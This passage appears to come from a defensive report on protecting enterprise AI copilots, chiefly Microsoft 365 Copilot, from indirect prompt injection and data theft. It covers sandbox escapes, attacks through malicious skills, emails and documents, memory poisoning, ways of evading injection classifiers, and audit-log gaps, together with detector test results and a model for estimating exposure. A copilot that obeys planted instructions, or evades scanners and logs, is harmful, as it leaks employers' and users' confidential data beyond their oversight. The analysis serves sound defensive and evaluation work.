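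Attackers can also use skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an assistant follows to do a particular task. PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control* describes how a malicious skill that a user found online got past the network block in Microsoft's Cowork and let an attacker extract emails and files, even after the user pressed the stop button. PromptArmor, which sells AI-risk products, reported the flaw on 24 June 2026, and Microsoft had mitigated it by 19 August.

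Employees may not recognise a skill as software, because much of it can be ordinary written instructions. But a company should treat a skill that contains scripts like any other program from the internet, and have someone qualified review it before staff use it. The malicious skill in PromptArmor's demonstration also produced the document comparison the user had asked for, so a skill that does its job may still be unsafe.

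### Asking the user before anything leaves

Vendors can also make a copilot ask for permission before it acts, as with the emails Copilot drafts in Outlook. Microsoft says this can be "a very effective mitigation" against data theft and unintended actions, although it makes the software less convenient. Google says Gemini also asks for confirmation before certain risky actions.

Approval works best when the danger is visible. If a planted instruction made Copilot address a list of salaries to an unknown recipient, most employees would notice before pressing "send". They would be less likely to notice one confidential figure in an otherwise sensible draft to a real customer, or stolen data in a link's long URL. The person approving also has to know that the information is confidential, which a newly hired assistant answering the finance director's mail may not.

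User approval protects only the actions that require it. Antipov notes that the ReLeak attacks needed no extra permission from the user. Employees would not expect a confirmation message before an image loads or a server processes a file, and they would soon stop reading it if it appeared every time.

Whether people heed a browser warning depends heavily on the message. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt studied more than 25 million Chrome and Firefox warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but fewer than a quarter of either browser's warnings about malware and phishing. Approving a draft is a different task from dismissing a warning, so the percentages don't carry over directly. They are still evidence against assuming either that people approve everything or that a warning is enough to make them careful.

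Copilot users are likely to get into the habit of approving requests without checking them, because nearly every request is legitimate and checking comes to seem a waste of time. An employee who approves 40 drafts a day approves about 10,000 a year, and perhaps one of those, or none, contains stolen data.

A company can make approval more useful by asking for it less often. In agents it builds itself, it could allow routine internal updates and require confirmation only when data goes outside the company. The confirmation message should show the exact recipient and text, since a vague question such as "Allow this action?" gives the employee nothing to check. It is safer to block actions that an agent never needs to take, such as emailing customer records to a private address, than to ask an employee to approve them.

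## Third-party gateways, prompt-injection scanners and logs

Employees who approve thousands of drafts a year will miss a bad one, so companies often look for software to do the checking. Security firms and Microsoft sell products that inspect a copilot's inputs or outputs. Most of these products use a classifier to look for prompt injection, so their detection is probabilistic. They also can't detect planted text that never passes through them.

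### What each product can inspect

The products fall into five main groups:

- **Network proxies**, also called gateways, sit between employees' devices and the internet. They decrypt traffic, inspect it and pass it on.
- **Browser extensions** read the page in the employee's browser, including the question she types and the answer she gets.
- **API scanners** connect to the tenant through a programming interface and read mail, files, settings or logs there.
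- **Mail filters** examine emails before delivery. Some look for instructions aimed at an AI model as well as for phishing.
- **Pre-action checks** receive a description of what an AI agent is about to do, and allow or block it.

The table shows what each can inspect at the four stages of an attack on a copilot that runs in the vendor's cloud.

| Product | Planted text arrives | Copilot retrieves it | Model obeys it | Data leaves |
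|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | Rarely | No | Only through the answer | Only from the employee's device |
| Browser extension | Only on pages open in the browser | No | Only through the answer | Images and links in the browser |
| API scanner | In mail and files it may read | Afterwards, from logs | Afterwards, from stored answers | Rarely |
| Mail filter | Email only | No | No | No |
| Pre-action check | No | Sometimes, in earlier tool results | As a proposed action | Only through a tool |

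A mail filter is in the best position to stop an emailed attack, because it gets the planted text before Copilot does. It doesn't help when the text arrives in a shared document or on a web page. An API scanner can cover documents too, but if it scans them after they arrive, Copilot may use them first.

### What a proxy misses

Microsoft sells a network product called Prompt Shield, which is easily confused with its Prompt Shields classifier. According to the preview documentation, customers must install a client on each Windows device and let the service decrypt traffic. Elsewhere, Microsoft says the approach "validates every AI interaction before it reaches the language model".

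A clean scan from a proxy is misleading in a zero-click attack. Suppose an employee asks Copilot what a supplier agreed to last month. The proxy inspects her question, finds nothing wrong and passes it on. Microsoft's servers then search her mailbox, pick out the planted email and give it to the model. The search and retrieval don't cross the company's network, so the proxy inspects her harmless question but not the email.

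A proxy could also inspect the answer on its way back and remove a suspicious image address, if the product does that. The planted email might have passed through the proxy too, when the employee's laptop downloaded it, but a scanner for AI prompts wouldn't normally check ordinary mail. Copilot can also read the cloud copy of the email even if the laptop is off.

According to its preview documentation, Prompt Shield also checks text prompts but not files, truncates prompts longer than 10,000 characters and doesn't support Gemini. Microsoft's explicit forward proxy, a separate preview feature, may not carry Copilot's traffic at all. *Current Known Limitations* (2026), from Entra Diff, which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that customers shouldn't send Office 365 traffic through that proxy.

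Proxies are more useful for an agent that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can route everything the agent fetches through a gateway that can scan outside text before it reaches the model. Proxies are also good at stopping employees from sending company files to unapproved chatbots. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Internet Access* reproduces a notice about a Microsoft feature that inspects files on the network for this purpose, with general availability planned by September 2026.

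### How a detection classifier works

Developers train a classifier on text that people have labeled as an injection or harmless. The classifier gives each new text a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the product flags any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Judging a detector therefore requires both its detection rate (the share of attacks it flags) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless texts it flags). A detector that flagged everything would have a perfect detection rate, but it would also flag all harmless text.

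Some products instead use a language model as a judge, asking it whether a text contains instructions for the assistant. This costs more per item, but the judge can consider context, such as what the user asked for. A third method, used in a detector called TaskTracker built by Microsoft researchers, compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads outside text for signs that its task has changed.

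All three have to separate malicious instructions from the legitimate ones common in business email. For example, "Please send the signed contract to our lawyer today" could be a routine request or an attack.

### Tests with attackers who adapt

The most relevant public test for a mail-reading copilot is a contest that Microsoft researchers and others ran between December 2024 and April 2025. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants made 461,640 attempts, 370,724 of them in the first phase. In each attempt, a participant emailed a simulated assistant and tried to make it send an unauthorised message. An attempt succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the email got past the defences, and the model sent the right content to the right address. Participants knew which defences they faced and got feedback on every attempt.

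Fewer than 1% of attempts in the first phase succeeded completely. But attackers can try many times, so the researchers also counted how many teams eventually succeeded. In the level closest to data theft, participants had to steal a profit forecast from another email. When the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, 60% of teams that tried beat Microsoft's text classifier, 32% beat the judge and 17% beat all the defences together.

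The researchers later reran the detectors on emails that had made the assistant send a message. Microsoft's classifier caught 60% of the first-phase emails, and an updated version caught 68%. The two versions caught 43% and 49% of the second-phase emails, which participants wrote after facing stronger defences. The judge caught 99.4% of the first-phase emails and 96.5% of the second-phase ones. Several of the researchers worked for Microsoft, so they had no obvious reason to make its classifier look bad.

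The contest's models are now old, so its success rates are a poor guide to today's assistants. The collected attacks worked against the later GPT-5 about 23% of the time without further tuning. Newly generated attacks worked against GPT-5.2 in 10 of 500 attempts, although nobody had refined them through trial and error.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The researchers used software that proposed an attack, measured how well it worked and revised it, and they also ran a contest with more than 500 people. For most of the defences, over 90% of the attacks succeeded.

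Four of the 12 defences were detectors. The automated attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard, an academic design. The NCSC cites this study and also warns buyers about products that claim to stop prompt injection.

The software received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, which an outsider emailing someone else's copilot would not see. It is therefore fair to treat the result as a test of whether a determined attacker can get past the detectors, not as a forecast that 90% of real attacks will succeed. Still, an attacker can get useful feedback by buying the same copilot and scanner and practising in his own tenant.

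### Detectors on material they were not trained on

Vendors often advertise their detectors' accuracy on a public benchmark, a fixed collection of test cases. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) checked whether these scores predict how detectors perform inside an agent. Liu ran 15 openly available detectors on tool results returned to agents in two simulated workplaces, and compared them with each detector's threshold set to give a 1% false-alarm rate.

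PIGuard caught 95% of the attacks in the BIPIA benchmark but only 2% of those in AgentDojo, one of the simulated workplaces. Its developers had trained it on more than a thousand BIPIA examples. Liu concluded that the form of the training material mattered more than the attacks in it, because PIGuard did no better on attack texts from its training when they appeared inside unfamiliar tool results. The best detector in both workplaces, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% and 100% of attacks with almost no false alarms. Its developers had trained it on similar material, and it caught only 38% of attacks in BIPIA.

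At their normal settings, the detectors flagged from 0% to over 90% of harmless tool results, depending on the detector. One gave its highest danger score to a message confirming a password update. The second version of Protect AI's detector flagged about 1% of business emails but 30% of harmless AgentDojo results, enough to interrupt 69% of the tasks.

Judges' results also vary with the wording of their instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), changing only that wording raised a judge's detection rate for indirect injections from 11% to 93% and its false alarm rate from 1.4% to 18.9%.

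Liu couldn't test closed commercial products, which may perform better. But he used only fixed attacks, and the detectors would probably catch fewer attacks from someone who adapts. A buyer should ask a vendor to run its detector on a sample of the company's own mail and documents, and to report both rates at the threshold the company would use.

### Ten malicious items in a million

Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company scans a million items a day, ten of them malicious, with a detector that catches 99% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless items. On average, the detector catches 9.9 attacks a day (10 × 0.99) and raises about 10,000 false alarms (999,990 × 0.01), so only about one alert in a thousand is real.

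If each alert takes three minutes to check, the false alarms take 500 hours a day, the work of more than 60 full-time analysts. Improving the detection rate to 100% would hardly change this. Reducing false alarms would:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

A vendor needs a lot of harmless mail to show that its detector reaches the bottom row. The LLMail-Inject researchers calibrated their detectors partly on 300 synthetic emails. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails would have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of 300. To show with similar confidence that the rate is below 0.001%, a vendor would need to test about 300,000 harmless emails without a false alarm.

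A product can avoid swamping analysts by silently withholding flagged items from the copilot, but employees may then get incomplete answers. If an answer would normally draw on 20 items and the filter wrongly removes 1% of items at random, about 18% of answers lose at least one source (1 − 0.99²⁰). That may be tolerable if the copilot tells the user, but the missing item could be the email that cancels an order.

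Scanning only external mail reduces false alarms. If 200,000 of the million items are external and include all ten attacks, false alarms fall to about 2,000 a day without the detector missing any more attacks. The company would still miss one malicious item every ten days on average, and more if attackers had tested their attacks against the detector.

### The case for adding layers

Security vendors can reply that nobody should expect one product to stop every attack. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to combine several defences, though it acknowledges that this adds complexity, delays and false alarms.

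The contest supports the argument that layered defences make attacks harder. Teams that beat Microsoft's classifier needed an average of 89 attempts before their first success, while those that beat the judge needed 506. In the second phase, no team beat the full set of defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking detectors didn't remove the underlying weakness, but they consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers.

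These findings are compatible. Layers can defeat an attacker who sends the same email to 10,000 companies, because he has little reason to spend weeks on one of them. They offer less protection to a company whose secrets are worth that effort. A layer also adds little if it repeats a weakness of the one before it, and a proxy can't make up for a classifier's error on a planted email if the proxy never receives that email.

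Some of these products' most useful features detect problems other than injections. An API scanner can find files open to the whole company, and a proxy or browser extension can find employees using unapproved AI tools. Both problems are common, and detecting them doesn't require guessing an attacker's intentions. Microsoft already sells tools for both, so a customer should compare a new product with what its existing licences include.

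### Checks before an agent acts

A pre-action check can be stronger than a scanner because it examines what the agent is about to do. Microsoft lets customers connect an outside service to run such checks on agents they build in Copilot Studio. Before each tool use, the agent sends the proposed action to the service, which has one second to allow or block it. Microsoft (2026) describes how its security product, Defender, can run these checks.

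If an agent reads supplier emails and can also send mail, a company could write its own check that blocks every message to an address outside the company, whether or not an email contained an injection. The check would be a deterministic control on sending mail, provided the company also changed the default for failures. According to Microsoft, the agent normally goes ahead if the service fails or takes too long to answer. An administrator can choose to block the request instead, but should test that setting, because Microsoft also states on the same page that the tool runs after one second without a decision.

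The connection covers custom agents that choose their own tools as they work, but not "classic" agents, which follow fixed steps. The documentation doesn't extend this coverage to the standard Microsoft 365 Copilot that most employees use. The connection also can't stop data from leaving without a tool call, for example when a browser loads an image.

Products differ in how much they examine. Copilot Studio sends them the proposed action along with the user's request, recent conversation and earlier tool results. Zenity says its product analyses this context. CrowdStrike's product analyses only the tool's name and inputs, according to Pangea's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collectors*. It also can't remove sensitive data from an action, even if an administrator configures it to, because Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block". Instead, CrowdStrike's product reports the problem and lets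 the unchanged action through.

### The access these products need

A security product needs access to a company's data to inspect it. A proxy decrypts employees' traffic, and a scanner that reads every mailbox has access to more data than the finance director does. An intruder who took over such a product could get the company's secrets without attacking the copilot.

One of the tenant's most powerful administrators must consent to connecting CrowdStrike's check. The service can log employees' messages and conversation history, but the customer can choose to record only metadata. Microsoft warns that outside providers may store data in another region and under different policies. A hospital or law firm would have to settle those terms before turning the product on.

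Browser extensions deserve particular care because employees can often install them without help. According to TechInformed, Microsoft reported in March 2026 that malicious extensions posing as AI assistants had been installed about 900,000 times and were active in more than 20,000 business tenants. A company can reduce this risk by allowing only extensions it has reviewed.

A language model used as a judge also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to fool it as well as the copilot.

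### What Copilot's audit records contain

Logs can't stop an attack, but they may help a company work out what happened. If an organisation has auditing enabled, Microsoft automatically creates a record each time someone uses Copilot. The record includes:

- who used Copilot, when and in which application
- the files, emails and other items that Copilot accessed, with any sensitivity labels
- whether a policy blocked access to an item
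- whether Microsoft detected an indirect prompt injection in a particular item
- whether Microsoft detected an attempt by the user to get around Copilot's rules
- whether Copilot searched the web

The record identifies the question and answer by number but doesn't contain their text. TechInformed reports that under Microsoft's June 2026 investigation playbook, investigators use other Purview tools to find the text. The playbook also relies on several security products and powerful administrator roles, so a small company may not be able to follow all of it.

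Microsoft (2026) recommends starting such an investigation by establishing who used the AI system and when, then what it accessed, and only then weighing the alerts. That order is sensible because alerts are unreliable on their own. For instance, the playbook treats more than 50 Copilot events by one user in an hour as worth checking, but a heavy user or an automated process could easily exceed that.

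In March, Microsoft (2026) published an earlier, broader playbook on prompt abuse. It has five steps: find out which AI tools employees use, monitor prompts, restrict access, investigate suspicious activity and keep the controls up to date. In its worked example, a finance analyst asks an unapproved AI tool to summarise a news article, and text hidden in the link makes the summary misleading, but no data leaves the company.

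Filters and guardrails are mostly probabilistic defences, so the playbook's claim that they ensure hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries" is too strong. Its statement that prompt abuse can leave "no obvious trace" is more realistic.

### Whether a customer can tell that it was attacked

Suppose a planted email made the finance director's Copilot leak an acquisition price. The audit record might show that she asked a question at 10:14 and that Copilot read a supplier's email and a board paper. This would look much like her normal activity, because she often works with both kinds of document.

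The injection flag is most useful for finding failed attacks. If Microsoft's detector recognises the planted text, the flag identifies the email, and the security team can look for copies in other mailboxes. But an attack that succeeds has probably evaded the detector, so a record without a flag doesn't rule out an attack.

Investigators would also struggle to show that data had left, because Microsoft's description of the record includes no field for connections its servers make while displaying an image or processing a saved file. If the company kept the copilot's answer and had permission to read it, investigators might find a strange address there.

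If researchers or Microsoft publish details of the malicious emails, the customer can search its mailboxes for matches, then use the audit records to check whether Copilot read any of them and what else it accessed at the time. This gives a reasonable list of data that may have leaked, though it can't prove a theft.

Copilot records have to last until a vulnerability becomes public. When customers pay for records of non-Microsoft AI applications, Microsoft keeps those records for 180 days. If a company's Copilot records had the same limit, those from before 13 December 2024 would have been gone when EchoLeak became public on 11 June 2025. Companies should check how long they keep their Copilot records and consider copying them to longer-term storage.

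### Gaps in the records

In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security-training company, found that Copilot could summarise a file without recording the access in the audit log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that this depended on how the user phrased the request and could happen by accident. Another security company's chief technology officer had disclosed the problem a year earlier. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed it by 18 August, but told Korman it didn't plan to notify customers. heise online's *AI assistant* also covered the flaw.

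Korman was mainly worried about dishonest employees, but the flaw also matters for prompt injection. Planted instructions can influence how Copilot words its answer, so an attacker might have been able to keep the stolen file out of the log. Nobody has reported such an attack. Still, when a company investigates an incident from before the fix, a missing record is only weak evidence that Copilot did not access a file.

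A second gap affected agents built in Copilot Studio. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that in August and September 2025 Microsoft failed to log four kinds of administrative change. Someone with editing rights could have removed an agent's sign-in requirement, switched off its conversation logging and published the new version without leaving the expected records. An anonymous outsider could then have questioned the agent without creating a normal Copilot record.

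Microsoft fixed the logging by early October, but in later tests Datadog found that two of the four changes again went unrecorded some or all of the time. This was still true when Datadog published its findings in March 2026. Microsoft said it couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software, but it gives a detailed timeline and lists the events it tested, so customers can check the result.

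Other gaps in the logs may be by design. According to an undated Microsoft training page, Copilot's audit records don't identify the device used, and Microsoft doesn't support auditing Copilot in Teams when transcripts are off. The page may be out of date, so administrators should test both points before relying on the logs.

In a simple version of this test, an administrator asks Copilot about a harmless file in each application the company uses, changes a setting on a test agent, and looks for the matching records. Datadog waited 24 hours before concluding that a record was missing. A company should repeat the test regularly, because two of the events Datadog tested disappeared from the logs again after Microsoft had fixed the problem.

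## How far the controls reduce exposure when tested against known attacks

A company that can't tell from its logs whether an attack succeeded can't judge its controls by counting thefts, but it can work out what each control would have done at each stage of the attacks that researchers have published. In the table, "labels" means sensitivity labels enforced by a DLP rule, and "extra scanner" means a prompt-injection scanner that the customer uses in addition to Microsoft's own.

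| Attack | Narrower retrieval scope | Labels | External-email block | Web search off | Extra scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Limits the loss: Copilot can't fetch hidden files | Limits the loss: Copilot skips labelled items | Stops it: the instructions came in an outside email | No effect: data left in an image request | Unknown: Microsoft's own classifier missed it |
| SearchLeak | Limits the loss: covers files but not the mailbox | Limits the loss: covers labelled files and emails but not calendar invitations | Limits the loss: hides security codes sent by outside services | No effect: the browser contacted Bing itself | Unknown: the link led to a genuine Microsoft address |
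| ChatMate | Limits the loss: the attacker works through the user's Copilot | Limits the loss: for the same reason | Unknown: depends on how the document arrives | No effect: data left through the code sandbox | Unknown: depends on whether it reads the document first |
| CoSnitch | Limits the loss: only if the user disconnects accounts | No effect: the rule covers the work product | No effect: the rule covers the work product | No effect: the setting covers the work product | Unknown: the outgoing requests looked routine |
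| ReLeak | Limits the loss: Copilot can't fetch hidden files | Limits the loss: Copilot skips labelled items | Stops it: all three chains began with an email | No effect: no chain used web search to send data out | Unknown: Microsoft's own protections missed all three |

These verdicts are inferred from how each attack worked and how Microsoft describes each control, not from rerunning the attacks with the controls turned on. They also don't account for whether a control existed at the time of the attack.

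### Blocking the planted email

The external-email block is the only control in the table that stops an attack outright, and it stops both of the zero-click ones. Aim Labs found several versions of EchoLeak, each with a different way to get data out. One needed the victim to click a link, another needed the victim to accept an invitation to a SharePoint site, and the final version needed neither. ReLeak added three more ways to get data out. Because all six attack paths began with an email, blocking outside email would have stopped them even if the customer didn't know how the data would get out.

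Customers had no such block during EchoLeak, but the preview was available for all the months between Cato's first report on ReLeak and Microsoft's last fix. A company that had already turned it on would probably have been safe throughout from attacks emailed directly from outside, but not from attacks in quoted replies or from hijacked internal accounts.

The block can't keep out instructions that arrive by another route. SearchLeak's instructions came in a link, which Varonis says an attacker could send by email, Teams, Slack or WhatsApp. But the block might still have limited what the attack could steal. Varonis' demonstration stole the title of an email containing a security code. Such codes usually come from outside services, and with the block on, Copilot shouldn't be able to use those emails.

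That verdict assumes the rule covers Copilot's search feature, which SearchLeak attacked. According to Microsoft's April 2026 documentation, its DLP rules for labels work in Copilot, Copilot Chat, and Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but the documentation doesn't list the search feature separately. The same uncertainty applies to labels in the SearchLeak row. An administrator can settle both questions by using the search feature to look for a labelled test file and a harmless message from outside the organisation.

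ChatMate is harder to judge because Lahav's account begins when a user asks Copilot about a malicious document. The block might help if the document is still attached to an outside email, but it wouldn't if somebody has already saved it to SharePoint.

### What the attacker could still take

Narrower scope and labels limit the loss in all four attacks on the work version of Copilot, because each attacker depends on what the victim's Copilot can read. Neither control covers everything, though. EchoLeak could take anything in the model's context, which according to Aim Labs included the whole chat history and the files Copilot had fetched. If an employee had pasted part of a contract into the chat earlier, a label on the original file wouldn't have protected the pasted text.

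Labels have two further gaps against SearchLeak. The attack could collect meeting details, including attendees and notes, but Microsoft's DLP rule for labels doesn't support calendar invitations. Copilot may also still cite an item whose contents the rule blocks. Varonis stole an email's title in its demonstration, but it is unclear whether an attacker could extract a title that appears only in a citation.

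ChatMate makes a narrower scope more valuable. In the other attacks, the attacker normally has to decide in advance what to ask for. With ChatMate, he could read Copilot's complete answer and then type another request. He might learn a project's code name from a routine status report and use it to find the budget. Hiding a few obviously sensitive sites helps less against an attacker who can keep searching, so forgotten project sites matter more than they would in a single theft.

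ChatMate also broke out of the sandbox into the machine hosting it. It is unclear whether an attacker could reach company data from there without going through Copilot. If so, settings that restrict Copilot's search might not apply. They should apply if the attacker sends prompts to the victim's assistant, as Lahav describes.

Microsoft 365 controls are mostly irrelevant to CoSnitch, which attacked Copilot Personal. Disconnecting accounts that the assistant doesn't need is more useful. Varonis recommends this, and it doesn't require a Varonis product. Disconnecting them wouldn't remove instructions that a malicious page had already written into the assistant's memory. Varonis found that changing the password doesn't remove these either, so the user has to delete them in the memory settings.

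CoSnitch may be relevant to companies even though it concerns a consumer product. In Reprompt, an earlier attack on Copilot Personal, Varonis first used a link to give Copilot instructions. Its researchers were surprised when the technique also worked in the enterprise search feature, which was supposed to have additional guardrails.

### Web search and scanners

Turning off web search has no effect on any attack in the table. In the four attacks on the work product, the data left by another route. Lahav contrasts Reprompt, which used the internet access Microsoft had given Copilot, with ChatMate, which escaped the sandbox to create its own connection.

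CoSnitch sent data out by having the assistant open a web page. If a similar flaw appeared in Microsoft 365 Copilot, turning off web search might well prevent this, but an administrator would need to check whether the setting also stops Copilot from opening a web address supplied in a prompt. Five published attacks are too few to show that the setting is useless, and a list of successful attacks leaves out any that a control prevented.

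The scanner column is "unknown" throughout because these accounts give results only for Microsoft's own defences, which did badly. Aim Labs got past the classifier by writing its email as if the instructions were meant for the human recipient. Faisal reports that Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of the three ReLeak chains. In ChatMate, Copilot refused to run openly suspicious code but usually ran it when the researchers disguised it as routine work. It still refused the disguised code on rare occasions, an inconsistency typical of probabilistic controls.

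Another company's scanner might have caught some of these attacks. Aim Labs calls detecting an email like EchoLeak's "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)" and says it has developed a guardrail against such attacks. It doesn't give the guardrail's detection rate or false-alarm rate in its write-up, so a buyer can't tell from the write-up how much protection the guardrail would add.

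### A formula for exposure

A table of past attacks can't tell a company how often to expect an incident or how much a control would save. For a rough estimate, it can treat each way of planting instructions as a route and multiply four numbers:

expected incidents a year = A × R × O × C

- A is the number of attempts a year by that route.
- R is the chance that the copilot retrieves the planted text.
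- O is the chance that the model obeys it.
- C is the chance that an outbound channel is open.

Exposure is then the sum over all routes, multiplied by the value of the data an attack can reach:

exposure = Σ (A × R × O × C) × V

If some routes reach more valuable data than others, the company should multiply each route by its own V before adding them up.

The controls change different parts of the formula. An external-email block should reduce R to zero for direct outside email. A scanner lowers R if it removes planted text before Copilot reads it, and closing an outbound channel lowers C. Permission clean-ups and labels mostly lower V. Each later factor applies only to attempts that got through the previous stage, so O is the chance that the copilot obeys the planted text once it has retrieved it.

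### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. Suppose outsiders send a company 20 planted emails and plant four shared documents each year:

- Email: 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.3 incidents a year
- Shared documents: 4 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 incidents a year

The total is 0.4 incidents a year, or one every two and a half years on average. If each incident does 100 units of harm, the expected loss is 40 units a year.

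Blocking outside email prevents 0.3 incidents a year and cuts the total by 75%. But if attackers respond by moving ten of the 20 blocked attempts to shared documents, that route gets 14 attempts and produces 0.35 incidents a year (14 × 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5). The total then falls by only 12.5%.

If the company also labels its files and a DLP rule hides 60% of the data's value from Copilot, each incident does 40 units of harm instead of 100. The expected loss then falls to 14 units a year, 65% below the starting point.

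| Controls and attackers' response | Incidents a year | Harm per incident | Expected loss a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 0.40 | 100 | 40 | – |
| Email block, nobody switches | 0.10 | 100 | 10 | 75% |
| Email block, ten attempts switch | 0.35 | 100 | 35 | 12.5% |
| Labels only | 0.40 | 40 | 16 | 60% |
| Both, nobody switches | 0.10 | 40 | 4 | 90% |
| Both, ten attempts switch | 0.35 | 40 | 14 | 65% |

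Labels alone reduce exposure by 60%. Adding the email block raises the reduction to 90% if attackers give up, but only to 65% if half of them switch to another route. The block's value therefore depends heavily on how attackers respond, which the company can't observe beforehand. The labels' value depends less on the response because they hide the same files however the instructions arrive.

### When attackers switch routes

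In the example, each email has a 1.5% chance of causing an incident (0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5), and each document has a 2.5% chance. If attackers moved 12 of the blocked attempts to documents, the block would have no net benefit. If they moved all 20, the total would rise to 0.6 incidents a year, 50% more than with no controls.

Attackers probably used email in the first place because it takes less effort. Anyone can email a known address, but planting a document may require access to a shared folder or an employee willing to save the file. If a document takes four times as much effort, attackers could plant only five documents with the effort that went into 20 emails. The total would then fall by 44%, to 0.225 incidents a year. Closing an easy route can therefore help even when the remaining routes work better per attempt.

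The email block leaves the document route open. Asböck notes that Copilot can still use SharePoint and OneDrive, and ChatMate shows that a document can carry an attack. A company that turns on the block should therefore deal with outsiders' documents at the same time. If it hid half of the documents that Copilot would otherwise retrieve, R for that route would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. Even if ten attempts switched to documents, the total would be 0.175 incidents a year, a cut of 56% instead of 12.5%.

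After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the same team found three more ways to get data out, known as ReLeak. Antipov says AI agents helped, which suggests that finding new routes is getting easier. But security researchers get publicity for defeating a well-known product, whereas a criminal may prefer to send ordinary phishing emails to a company with weaker defences. ReLeak is therefore better evidence that attackers can switch routes than that they often do.

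### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that its factors are independent, but they probably are not. For example, an outbound channel may be open to every attacker for the first half of the year, until a server-side fix closes it. If the 20 emails arrive evenly over the year, ten arrive while the channel is open and cause 0.3 incidents on average. If attackers know about the flaw and send 16 of the emails while the channel is open, they cause 0.48 incidents on average, or 60% more.

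Averages across employees can mislead in the same way. Suppose an executive uses Copilot constantly, giving it a 50% chance of retrieving a planted email, and her data is worth 180 units. A colleague seldom uses it, with a 10% chance of retrieval and 20 units of data. Multiplying the average chance (30%) by the average value (100 units) gives an exposure of 30 units. Calculating each person's exposure first (90 and 2 units) and then averaging gives 46. A company whose heaviest Copilot users also have the widest access would underestimate its exposure if it used averages.

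Attackers can also change the factors. If covering several topics in one email, as in EchoLeak, doubled R from 0.3 to 0.6, email incidents would double too. A company that estimates O from crude attacks will underestimate it for skilled ones.

The remaining assumption is that controls work as documented. Microsoft's label rule and external-email block are both DLP rules that an administrator sets up in the same Copilot location in Purview, so one fault might disable both. In the earlier example where both are on and nobody switches, the expected loss is 4 units a year. If each rule failed 5% of the time, that loss would rise to about 4.9 units if the failures were independent and 5.8 if they always coincided.

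The yearly averages are close, but during a joint failure the company would return to its original level of risk without knowing it. Five per cent of a year is 18 days, and the label fault of January 2026 lasted at least 20 days for some customers. This is a good reason to combine DLP rules with permission clean-ups. SharePoint checks permissions separately, so a broken DLP rule wouldn't let an employee's Copilot open a file she has no right to read.

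### What field evidence can and can't settle

Published tests cover parts of the formula. Office 365 IT Pros tested the external-email block, and the result supports setting R to zero for plain outside email. The small test of the label rule supports lowering V. Neither test involved an attacker trying to get around the control.

The LLMail-Inject contest came closer to measuring a whole attack. Its first-phase success rate was under 1%, so the invented 1.5% for email doesn't seem wildly unrealistic, although the contest's conditions differed from those of a real attack. The contest also didn't measure how much a customer's labels or site restrictions would have reduced the loss.

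The evidence lacks a test that runs the same attacks on one tenant with no customer controls, with each control alone, and with all of them together. Attackers would need time to adapt to each set-up. The results would also need to include the value of the stolen data, because a control that halved the loss without reducing the number of successful attacks would otherwise look useless.

Customers can't fill in the table by repeating the published attacks, because they can't run the unrepaired version of Copilot. Researchers who find a flaw can test the controls against it before Microsoft repairs it. Cato's team had working attacks while the external-email block was in preview, but neither Antipov nor Faisal mentions testing them with the block on. If researchers reported such a test whenever they disclosed a flaw, customers would learn far more about which settings to use.

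A company can hire a red team, a group that attacks its systems with permission, but a small exercise may provide little evidence. If each planted email has a 1.5% chance of success, there is a 74% chance that all 20 emails in an exercise will fail even with no customer controls (0.985²⁰). The company could then credit a new product for a result it would have got anyway. The team would need to send about 1,500 emails in each configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 1.5% to 0.5%, by the usual statistical standard.

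Testing one stage at a time takes far fewer trials than testing a whole attack. To test a block that keeps Copilot from retrieving outside email, an administrator could send 50 harmless emails from an outside account, each about a different invented project, and ask Copilot about every project. If Copilot finds 45 with the block off and none with it on, the block clearly works for direct email. She could then repeat the test with quoted replies and saved attachments, where the block is more likely to fail. This measures only retrieval, but it is still useful because Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never receives.

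Incident data is even harder to interpret. Aim Labs says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers, but how reassuring that is depends on how likely a theft was to be noticed. If each theft independently had a 10% chance of being discovered, there would be about a 5% chance that 28 thefts all went unnoticed. With a 1% chance of discovery, the same would be true of about 300 thefts. A company shouldn't enter zero attempts in the formula just because it has never found one.

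## What security agencies and industry analysts advise

A company that can't measure how well its controls work has to rely partly on expert advice. Security agencies, standards bodies and research firms offer some, but much of it is for people who build AI systems, so a company that buys Copilot can follow only part of it.

### The NCSC's argument

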